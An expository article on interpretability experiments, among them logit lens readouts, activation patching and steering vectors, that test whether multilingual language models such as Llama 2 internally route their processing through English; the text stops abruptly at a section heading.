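# Testing by causal intervention whether a large language model reasons internally in English

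## The question, the models and the ways of intervening

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most such models learned mainly from English text but can answer in many other languages. For example, the training text for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, was 89.70% English, 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Pages with French and Chinese side by side must have been rarer still. Yet the model correctly translates a French word into Chinese when the user gives it a few examples of the task.

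An obvious explanation is that the model translates the French into English internally, does its work in English, and then translates the result into Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that many researchers and journalists assumed this. A 2023 ERR News article described a machine that thinks in English and switches to Estonian at the last moment. People also deliberately translate questions into English before giving them to a model, because this can improve the answer. Checking whether the model does this internally, without being asked, is harder because past the input it works with long lists of numbers instead of words.

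The percentages need some care because they come from an automatic language classifier and seem to count documents rather than words. The classifier labeled a further 8.38% of the text "unknown", and part of that is programming code. Wendler and colleagues calculate that 0.13% of the two trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) is 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. That is enough to explain where Llama 2 got its Chinese vocabulary, but not how knowledge that must come largely from English text becomes available in Chinese.

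Llama 2 is old by the standards of late 2026, but it suits this research. Anyone can download its weights, which are needed to alter the model's internal states. Meta also disclosed the mix of languages in its training data, which few developers do, as *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) points out. That paper estimated the mix behind other widely used open models from the text they produce at random, and found a strong lean towards English there too. Experimenters can still vary the mix by changing the model, because the declared training languages differ. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) lists only English for Gemma 2 27B, eight languages for Llama 3.1 70B and twenty-three for Aya 23 35B.

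### From a French word to a Chinese character

In an example prompt from Wendler and colleagues, each of the first four lines pairs a French word with its Chinese translation ("vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, "montagne" with 山). The fifth line gives "fleur", then the label for Chinese, and ends with an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, "flower".

A fixed procedure splits the prompt into tokens before the network processes it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Characters without their own token are encoded as strings of raw bytes, which would make any measurement unreliable. Wendler and colleagues therefore used only 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. This way, 花 and "flower" each get exactly one score from the model, and researchers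 can compare the two directly.

The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, written $h_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ and layer $l$. Each layer adds something to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP. (These formulas omit a rescaling step before each block.) Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, that state is a running sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what one layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of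 them cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j^{(l-1)}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one and depend on how well the states at $i$ and $j$ match. They determine which positions the head copies from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed after training, determine what it copies. A layer has many heads, and $a_i^{(l)}$ is the sum of their outputs. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

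This matters for the "fleur" prompt because the model makes its prediction at the last token, a quotation mark, which has nothing to do with flowers or Chinese. Attention has to bring over the concept and the output language from earlier tokens. The concept is FLOWER, in the notation for what a word and its translations have in common, and the label and the four finished lines show that the output language is Chinese.

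The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\; g\big(W_{\text{in}}\, x_i\big), \qquad x_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function (Llama 2 uses a more elaborate, gated version). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, relay a common way to think of it, as a memory: each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ responds to a pattern in the state, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ adds whatever goes with that pattern.

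After the last layer $L$, the output matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the state at the final position $n$ into scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = U h_n^{(L)}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, which differ in depth and in the length of the hidden state.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers in a hidden state |
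|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 |

### Reading a state early

Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so nothing stops anyone from applying the output matrix too soon. This trick is the logit lens:

$$P_l(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h_n^{(l)}\big)_t$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if layer $l$ were its last. On the "fleur" prompt, the intermediate layers decode to "flower" and only the final layers decode to 花. Wendler and colleagues found this pattern in all three sizes of Llama 2.

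Finding English words in the middle layers with the logit lens is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separates techniques that observe what a model represents from techniques that test what it uses, and the logit lens is of the first kind. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer rank high once later layers have added to the state. The lens may also miss information the answer depends on, because it picks up only the parts of a state that the output matrix turns into scores. Suppose "flower" is readable at layer 20. Later layers may convert that English form to 花. Or the state for the concept FLOWER may just lie closer to the output vector of "flower" than to that of 花, without any later layer using that fact. The readout would be the same in both cases, so it shows only a correlation between English words and middle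 layers.

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also found that the lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that the way a model encodes a given feature can drift from layer to layer. They proposed the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer so that the readout resembles the final output. This is an improvement for most purposes, but it is unsuitable for this question because a correction that learns to map middle states to the final Chinese answer will hide any English in those states. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for that reason.

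### Changing a state and watching the answer

An intervention distinguishes between the two explanations of "flower". If later layers depend on the English form, damaging or replacing it should degrade or change the answer, but if the English reading is a by-product, the answer should stay the same. The interventions below differ in what they put in place of the original state.

**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Call the run that supplies the state the donor run $D$, and the run that takes it the receiving run $R$:

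$$h_i^{(l)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(l)}(D)$$

The positions $i$ and $i'$ can differ. The receiving run then continues from the altered state, and the experimenter records how much the probabilities of the candidate answers change. Suppose the receiving run uses the "fleur" prompt, the donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of German "Buch" ("book"), and the experimenter copies the state at the final quotation mark. If the model still answers 花, the copied state did not yet determine the output language or the concept at that layer. If it answers "fiore", Italian for "flower", the state carried the output language but not the concept. If it answers 书, Chinese for "book", the state carried the concept but not the output language, and if it answers "libro", the state carried both. Repeating the swap layer by layer shows when the state begins to carry each. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues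 (2024) ran experiments of this design on Llama 2 in *Separating Tongue from Thought* and found that language and concept can change independently.

The choice of donor determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in". A donor prompt about the Louvre reveals the states that carry information about the landmark. The Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" reveals those that carry the language of the prompt, but may miss the components that recall the fact. Patching cannot detect what the two runs have in common. This is a problem here because, if the model put both "fleur" and "Buch" into English, the patch would exchange one English form for another, and the output could look the same as in a model with no English stage.

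The direction of copying also determines what an experiment tests. Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into a failing run tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. A model with two routes from "fleur" to 花, one through English and one direct, would still answer correctly after an experimenter disabled the English route, even if it normally used that route. In work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

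**Mean patching** replaces the single donor state with an average over $k$ donor runs:

$$h_i^{(l)}(R) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} h_{i_r}^{(l)}(D_r)$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states of $k$ donors that share a concept but differ in their languages. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Then the average is $z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_r z_{\ell_r}$, which keeps the concept part unchanged and mixes the language parts. If concept and language cannot be separated in this way, the model should be unable to translate the concept from the average.

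**A steering vector** is a direction $v$ that the experimenter adds to the state at a chosen strength $\beta$:

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + \beta v$$

A common way to compute a steering vector for a language, here Chinese, is to average the model's internal states over Chinese texts and subtract the average over English texts. Adding this vector to the model's internal state should push the output towards Chinese. The strength of the addition is adjustable, but the resulting state can fall outside the range that the model produces on its own.

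**Ablation** takes something out. In the crudest version the experimenter sets a component's contribution to zero, and in a gentler one replaces it with its average over many texts:

$$a_i^{(l)} \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_i^{(l)} \leftarrow \bar{a}^{(l)}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning to the network. An experimenter can also ablate a single direction $u$ of length one, by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it: $h \leftarrow h - (u^\top h)\,u$. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version that then fills the gap from a donor run:

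$$h(R) \leftarrow h(R) - \big(u^\top h(R)\big)u + \big(u^\top h(D)\big)u$$

This patches the state along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If $u$ carried only "Englishness", removing it from the "fleur" run would be close to the ideal test, but such a direction is hard to find.

**Causal tracing** damages the input and then repairs one state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to find where a model recalls facts such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. It takes three runs. A clean run produces the right answer $o$, and the experimenter saves its hidden states. A corrupted run gets random noise on the vectors of the subject's tokens (here, those of "fleur"), which usually spoils the answer. The last run has the same noise, except that the experimenter puts back one clean state at one position and layer. Two differences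 in the probability of $o$ measure the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a recovery score, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the repair had no effect, and 100 means that it fully restored the clean prediction. In the original experiment, on GPT-2 XL and 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

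Some experiments intervene on parts of a hidden state rather than the whole. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called sparse features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or flowers. Researchers can patch, add or ablate one feature at a time.

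All of these methods can mislead by breaking the model. Zeroing a component or adding heavy noise can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its failure in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the corruption method and the measure of success can change the conclusion. Results from adding noise are especially sensitive to its level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer despite the damage. A failed answer after an intervention is therefore stronger evidence when a control of the same size leaves the answer intact.

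### What "reasons in English" can mean

People who disagree about whether Llama 2 reasons in English are sometimes making different claims.

The weakest claim, English readout, is that hidden states in the middle layers decode to English words. It concerns the hidden states and the output matrix, and the logit lens is enough to establish it.

A stronger claim, which can be called English influence, is that English has shaped the model's internal states. The region for FLOWER might have the neighbours and boundaries of the English word, so that the model handles distinctions English draws more easily than those it lacks. Chinese 花, for instance, is also a verb meaning "to spend", but there would be no reason for flowers to be near money in a space shaped by English. English influence could be present even in a model that never forms an English word internally. Wendler and colleagues take a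 similar position, calling English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

The strongest claim, English dependence, is that the computation has to pass through an English form to get from "fleur" to 花, and fails or changes if that form is removed. Most people picture this when they say that a model thinks in English, and only an intervention can test it. English readout does not establish it, for the reasons above, and a lack of English readout would not refute it, because later layers could rely on an English form that the output matrix does not pick up.

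None of the three is about the language of a written chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models put into text before they answer. That language is visible in the output. A model may write its steps in Chinese while its middle layers decode to English throughout, or write them in English because its developers trained it to. Written steps also return to the model as input, so they affect what follows through visible text rather than through a hidden pivot. The model answers the "fleur" prompt with 花 in a single pass through its layers, without written steps.

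Three views of what happens during a forward pass have dominated the research. On the English pivot view, the model represents the content in English, then converts it into the output language. On the language-free view, the model represents the concept independently of any language and combines it with a separate representation of the output language. On the shared-space view, texts with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language, in a space biased towards the main training language, which is English for most models.

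## The view that models work through English

By working in English, a model could avoid learning the same facts separately in each language. Llama 2 learned most of its facts about flowers, rivers and chemistry from English text. If it can convert a Chinese question into an English form, it can use those facts, and it needs the small amount of Chinese text in its training data only to learn how to convert into and out of that form. However, a store of knowledge not tied to any language would avoid just as much repetition, so the case for English in particular has to come from experiments.

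### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues ran the first systematic test, with three tasks. The translation task is the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, each line gives the same Chinese word twice, and the model has to copy the fifth word. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and grow in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages. The repetition task is a useful contrast because a model can copy a word without understanding it, and so has no need to go through English.

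The repetition and cloze tasks each had 139 prompts, one for each of the 139 Chinese words. The translation task had 353 prompts into Chinese: 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian. The experimenters also ran the tasks with German, French and Russian as output languages. For these languages, they dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English translation, such as French "photographier" ("to photograph"), because that token would count for both languages.

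"Do Llamas Work in English?" applied the logit lens at the last token of each prompt, at every layer, and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English counterpart. Results on the translation and cloze tasks were similar across all three sizes of Llama 2. Neither word gets noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, English rises steeply and then declines while Chinese grows slowly, and Chinese overtakes it in about the last five layers. The English word is the first answer to get substantial probability, since the readout before its rise is close to a random guess. The entropy there, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is about 14 bits, compared with 15 for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

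The strongest support for the pivot view here is the absence of the input language. With the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of "fleur" stayed at zero throughout. If the middle layers simply held a mixture of languages, "fleur" should be readable as well as "flower", since it appears in the prompt. The prompt contains no English, so "flower" cannot be a leftover from it.

English also came before the output language when the output was German, French or Russian, when Llama 2 7B translated into Estonian, and when the model was Mistral 7B, which comes from a different developer. The exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains this, since all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian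 words. The detour through English may be smaller for languages that have tokens of their own.

Their own Estonian test fits this explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task. The simplicity of copying doesn't explain the exception either, because English still led the readout first when the model copied German, French and Russian words. The exception has no good explanation so far, but it shows that Llama 2 can produce a Chinese word without English leading the readout first.

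### A concept space nearer to English

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates the question into English and then starts afresh from the English word. Their reason comes from the geometry of the 70B model's hidden states during translation. They measured how much of a state $h$ lies in the directions that matter for the output scores, a quantity they call token energy. With $u_t$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $t$, it is

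$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean over } s, t \text{ of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator is large when the state points the same way as many token vectors. The denominator sets the scale, so that a typical token vector would score about 100%. The forward pass then falls into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
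|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy stays flat as the probability of the English word "flower" rises, and increases only when the Chinese word 花 takes over. If layers 41 to 70 held "flower" in the way the last layers hold 花, token energy should rise with the English word's probability. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that barely affect the token scores, where the model can keep the context or the output language.

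Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent a concept, such as FLOWER. In their account, the model saw so much English in training that the output vector of "flower" lies closer to this concept than the vector of 花 does, so the logit lens, which returns the closest word, gives "flower". The last ten layers then turn the concept into a Chinese word and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. English would then influence the model's concepts, but the model would not depend on English words to process Chinese.

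A defender of the pivot can reply that token energy measures closeness to output vectors, not to English. The model might store an English form in directions other than those it uses to output English. Even a state that is about to produce 花 reaches a token energy of only 30%, so the measure misses most of any state. The geometry is evidence against a literal English word in the middle layers, but it cannot rule out a form that is English in some deeper way.

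### Content words in whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar drew the stronger conclusion that models make their key decisions in a representation space closest to English, whatever the languages of the question and answer. Wendler and colleagues had tested one-word answers, but Schut and colleagues let models write freely, because open-ended writing requires a model to choose what to say as well as how to say it.

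The study tested Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Only Aya 23's listed training languages include Dutch and Mandarin. The prompts came from a new dataset of 72 target words, with ten open-ended prompts and ten example sentences per word in each language. GPT-4o wrote the material and native speakers corrected it.

Given the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, Llama 3.1 continues with phrases containing "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun). The logit lens shows the English words in the intermediate layers before the model writes the French ones, but it shows no English equivalents for the small words "du" and "le". In a Dutch example about people growing their own fruit, the logit lens shows "growing" several tokens before the model writes the verb "kweken". Schut and colleagues suggest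 that the model may plan words ahead in English.

To measure this, the experimenters had each model generate 720 sentences and checked, for every word, whether an English equivalent appeared among the words that the lens decoded. GPT-4o received each word in context with the list of decoded English words, picked the closest match and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). A word counted as routed through English if its match scored at least 4 (a close synonym). They checked 100 of these judgments by hand.

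| Model | Declared training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The margin of error for each language is about one percentage point. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, cannot be used to distinguish one language from the other. Fourteen of the Dutch target words and about as many of the French ones match the English spelling. Mandarin has no such words, and its shares still range from 41% to 71%, so shared spelling cannot account for most of the effect.

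The averages fall as the number of training languages rises, as one would expect if models rely on English because they lack a better alternative. The pattern is less consistent within a single model. French and German are among Llama 3.1's listed languages and Dutch and Mandarin are not, yet the model routes the two unlisted languages through English slightly less often. French and German are also listed for Mixtral, but its shares for them differ from Llama 3.1's by 6 and 13 points. Schut and colleagues consider model size as a second cause, since smaller models would have less room for separate representations. But Aya 23 has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and the lowest share of all. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that the smaller Aya 23 8B, when translating, activates languages related to the ones in use instead of a single pivot language.

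The absolute percentages are less reliable than the order of the models. The grading is generous. One worked example in GPT-4o's instructions gives "how" a 4 as a match for Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). That example lists eleven candidates, which leaves some room for lucky matches. The percentages also have no comparison figure, because the count includes an English equivalent wherever one turns up but doesn't record whether the Dutch or French word was readable just as early.

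Nouns and verbs go through English most often. In Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely do. This fits the view that a model chooses its content words in English and handles the grammar in the output language. If it composed a whole English sentence and then translated it, as is popularly thought, words like "the" and "of" would go through English too. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, though. French "du" can correspond to "of the", to "some" or to nothing, so GPT-4o would find fewer matches for it whichever view is correct.

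### Steering with English vectors

All of the evidence so far comes from reading models' internal states without changing them. The best evidence for the English view comes from an intervention in which Schut and colleagues tried to make a model write about a given topic in a given language, such as animals in Dutch.

1. They run the example sentences for "animal" in one language, say English, through the model and average the hidden states at a layer. From this they subtract the average over a contrasting set. For a word with a natural opposite, the contrast is that opposite ("good" against "bad"). For a word like "thermodynamics" it is a general set of sentences. The difference is the topic vector.
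2. They build a language vector in the same way, from Dutch sentences minus English ones.
3. They give the model an open Dutch prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence about seeing something special at the zoo, and add the vectors to its hidden states as it writes. The topic vector gets a strength of 5 and the language vector a strength of 10. These values had worked best on five words that the experimenters set aside for the purpose.
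4. They count a success if the sentence contains the target word and does not break down into stuttering or nonsense.

They then repeated the procedure with topic vectors from the other languages. In general, the English vectors worked best, ahead of vectors from the output language, even though the latter come from the kind of text the model is supposed to write. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. On average, steering worked at 20% to 40% of the layers, and the reported results come from the best layers.

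Schut and colleagues reason that in a language-free space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. Since English vectors work better, they infer that the model selects its content words in English. This result is stronger evidence than the percentages above because changing the hidden states changed the output. It also shows that the later layers can produce a Dutch word from a direction computed from English sentences.

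But adding a vector tests only whether the vector is enough to make a model write about a topic. A model might respond well to an added English direction but not use that direction when it writes about animals with nothing added. To show that the model depends on English, an experimenter would have to remove the English part and find that the model can no longer produce the Dutch sentence.

The vectors themselves were also much alike. Topic vectors for the same word from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. With both vectors scaled to length one, the Dutch vector is then

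$$v_{\text{Dutch}} = 0.8\, v_{\text{English}} + 0.6\, r$$

where $r$ is a direction at right angles to the English vector. The two share 64% of their squared length. Schut and colleagues stress the part that differs, and found that adding a language vector brings the topic vectors closer together. Still, most of what an English vector adds to the model is also in the Dutch one. The advantage of English has to come from the smaller part in which they differ, or from how well each vector captures what they share.

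### Capital cities in two languages

Two more experiments used facts about capital cities, with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their translations. The first was causal tracing. In all four models, restoring a clean state helped most at the subject's tokens in the middle layers, where the model probably identifies the country, and at a later stage where it recalls the capital. The layers were similar for every language.

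This rules out a model that keeps its French facts in one group of layers and its German facts in another. It does little to show which language the facts are stored in, because the traces would look similar if the model stored them in English, in no particular language, or separately for each language within the same layers.

The second experiment mixed the states of two prompts. Suppose again that a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. A mixture of the Dutch and English states, with weight $\alpha$ on the Dutch one, is then

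$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch prompt}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English prompt}} = z_{\text{OTTAWA}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{English}}$$

The weights on the answer add up to one, so the mixture keeps Ottawa at full strength while blending the languages. If the answer and the language do not combine as a sum, a half-and-half mixture should disrupt the model's answers. In most cases it did not, and the share of correct answers, in either language, lay between the shares for the two unmixed prompts. All four models were most likely to answer in English.

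Schut and colleagues see the preference for English as further evidence of an English-centered space. The smooth blending supports the rival view, that concept and language are separate, at least as well, because the equation is based on that separation. A model that works through English could pass the same test if both prompts had already taken on an English form and differed only in a marker for the output language.

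The preference for English answers may come from the last step alone. A model that has mostly written English may default to it when the signal for the output language is mixed. Schut and colleagues note that models often switch to English even on ordinary prompts in other languages, and say they did not correct for this.

### Why English vectors might work best without a pivot

The steering result bears most of the weight, so it matters what else could produce it. A topic vector computed from language $\ell$ can be written as

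$$v_\ell = s + d_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where $s$ is a topic direction that all languages share, $d_\ell$ is whatever is peculiar to the language, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is error from estimating the vector on a few sentences. On the pivot view, English wins because the later layers look for the English version of the topic, $s + d_{\text{English}}$. But English would also win if the later layers responded only to $s$ and the English vector contained less of the other two terms.

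The error is likely smaller for English. Each word has only ten example sentences, so a flaw in any one of them matters. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effects of steering vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviors. The English sentences were probably the best. GPT-4o's Dutch included a bouquet full of "levendige" (lively) roses, and native speakers had to correct such sentences. The models also split English words into fewer tokens. The target words average between 1.2 and 1.4 tokens in English, 1.6 to 2.3 in German and up to 3.5 in Mandarin for Mixtral. A model that reads English more accurately will also have more consistent states to average. Schut and colleagues designed the dataset to be equally steerable in every language, but this cannot make a model read every language equally well.

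The length of the vectors may matter too. The steering formula in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* multiplies the raw difference by a fixed strength, so a longer vector changes the model's states more. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, found that vector length can decide the outcome. They steered three small models towards positive or negative sentiment with vectors computed from word lists, either in English alone or pooled over eleven languages. The pooled vectors did better for most languages with medium or small amounts of training text, such as Basque and Hausa. The English vectors were so long that they overwhelmed the model's states for the smaller languages, and the output collapsed. Schut and colleagues tested larger models on larger languages, where the same length might have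 helped.

If estimation error is the explanation, averaging vectors over several languages should help, because the errors and each language's peculiarities partly cancel while $s$ remains. On the pivot view, averaging English with other languages should dilute the useful part, and leaving English out should be even worse.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, ran a comparison of this kind, although their aim was to make models write more idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm. They computed a vector for each figure of speech in up to six languages, from figurative examples minus literal image captions, and scaled all vectors to the same length. For each output language they compared its own vector with the mean of the other languages' vectors. They also tested the remainder of its own vector after removing the part that lies along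 this mean. When the output language was English, the share of texts with the intended figure of speech was:

| Model | No steering | English vector | Mean of the other languages | Remainder of the English vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.6% | 25.6% | 31.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 15.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19.8% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 18.4% |

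In all four models, a vector computed without any English steered English text better than the English vector did. The part of the English vector specific to English had almost no effect or a slightly negative one. Across all six languages, the mean of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the language-specific part did worse than the full vector in all 24.

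The German results from Qwen3-8B show that a model need not work in a foreign language just because that language's vector has a larger effect than the native one. German's own vector raised the rate by 12.4 points, while the English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish and Italian vectors each raised it by between 14.3 and 26.3 points. If a larger effect revealed the language in which a model chooses its words, Qwen3-8B would have to choose its German words in all five of those languages at once.

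Liu and colleagues steered towards figures of speech, which are a matter of style, whereas Schut and colleagues steered towards particular words, so their experiments are not the same. The figurative examples also differ from image captions in genre and register, and vectors for the wrong figure of speech raised the rate too, so Liu and colleagues may partly have steered towards livelier writing in general. Foreign vectors also did less well on Chinese, Italian and especially Bengali. The study weakens the inference but does not show that English had no special role in the four models Schut and colleagues tested. A direct check would repeat the topic experiment with vectors of equal length and reliability, and include an average over the non-English languages.

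English could remain the best source for steering in such a test even if no layer converts anything into English, because a shared space that leans towards English would produce the same result. If the states for all languages gather around a common region and English text lies nearest to its center, $d_{\text{English}}$ is small and the English vector is the closest to $s$.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLPs ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that a model performs better in a language the more its middle layers send that language's tokens to the same experts as English tokens. We would expect this if models work through English, but having plenty of training text in a language could also produce both the similar routing and the better performance.

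*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) steered routing towards the English pattern, which improved results by 1.9% on average, compared with 0.7% for the Chinese pattern. Steering towards English improved results in French, Spanish and Swahili, which share its script, but had no effect on Japanese, which improved with steering towards Chinese. If all content had to pass through English, steering towards English should have helped Japanese too.

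## The view that concepts are stored apart from any language

On the language-free view, a model combines a concept that belongs to no language with a separate signal for the output language. Steering is a poor test of this because it adds a vector to the model's existing activations. Patching replaces those activations, so an experimenter can take a concept from one prompt and an output language from another and see whether the model can combine them.

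Dumas and colleagues built their experiments on this idea. They first presented the work at a 2024 workshop, in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The full version, published at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds a test in which the model writes definitions. The main experiments use Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

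### When the language and the concept arrive

The donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of German "Buch" (BOOK), and the receiving prompt asks for the Chinese translation of French "citron" (LEMON). Each prompt begins with five solved examples. The experimenters patch the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time.

They then compare the probabilities of four answers, the two concepts in each of the two output languages. A concept can have several names in one language (SHOP in French can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique"), so they add up the probabilities of all its translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They use only the probability of each word's first token, and they leave out pairs of concepts whose words share a first token.

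Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer of the patch:

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the copied state determined |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese, "lemon") | nothing about the answer |
| 12–16 | "limone" (Italian, "lemon") | the output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (Italian, "book") | the output language and the concept |

A patch overwrites what the earlier layers gathered at the final position, but later layers can still retrieve information from the rest of the receiving prompt. After a patch at layer 5, they retrieve both the concept and the output language, and the model gives the same answer as it would without the patch. After a patch at layer 14, it answers "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The Italian must come from the copied state and the concept of lemon from the receiving prompt. So by layer 14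 the final position holds the output language but not yet the concept.

If the concept had arrived first, the mixed answer would have been 书, Chinese for "book". That answer did not become likely at any layer. (Researchers who studied how models recall facts found the opposite order.)

Dumas and colleagues tested the early layers with donor prompts that had the right format but paired unrelated words in random languages, so there was no task to solve. Copying the final token's state from such a prompt at layers 0 to 11 did not make the correct Chinese answer less likely. So in those layers the final token, a quotation mark, holds nothing specific to the translation and only marks where the answer should go. When they also destroyed the format by shuffling the donor prompt's characters, the correct answer became very unlikely.

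For the later layers, they used a patchscope, which copies a state into a prompt of repeated items ("king king", "1135 1135", "hello hello") and records what the model repeats next. They could read out the donor's concept in Italian from layer 16 on, which agrees with the table.

The separation is less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. These models give "limone" less often, which suggests that they compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The 200 pairs also combine only 41 donor concepts with 38 receiving ones, so the results are somewhat less certain than the number of pairs implies.

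The order of the two steps does not show how the model gets from "citron" to 柠檬 once it has identified Chinese as the output language. It might use a language-free concept, a rule for translating French into Chinese, or an English word as an intermediate step.

### Independent or entangled

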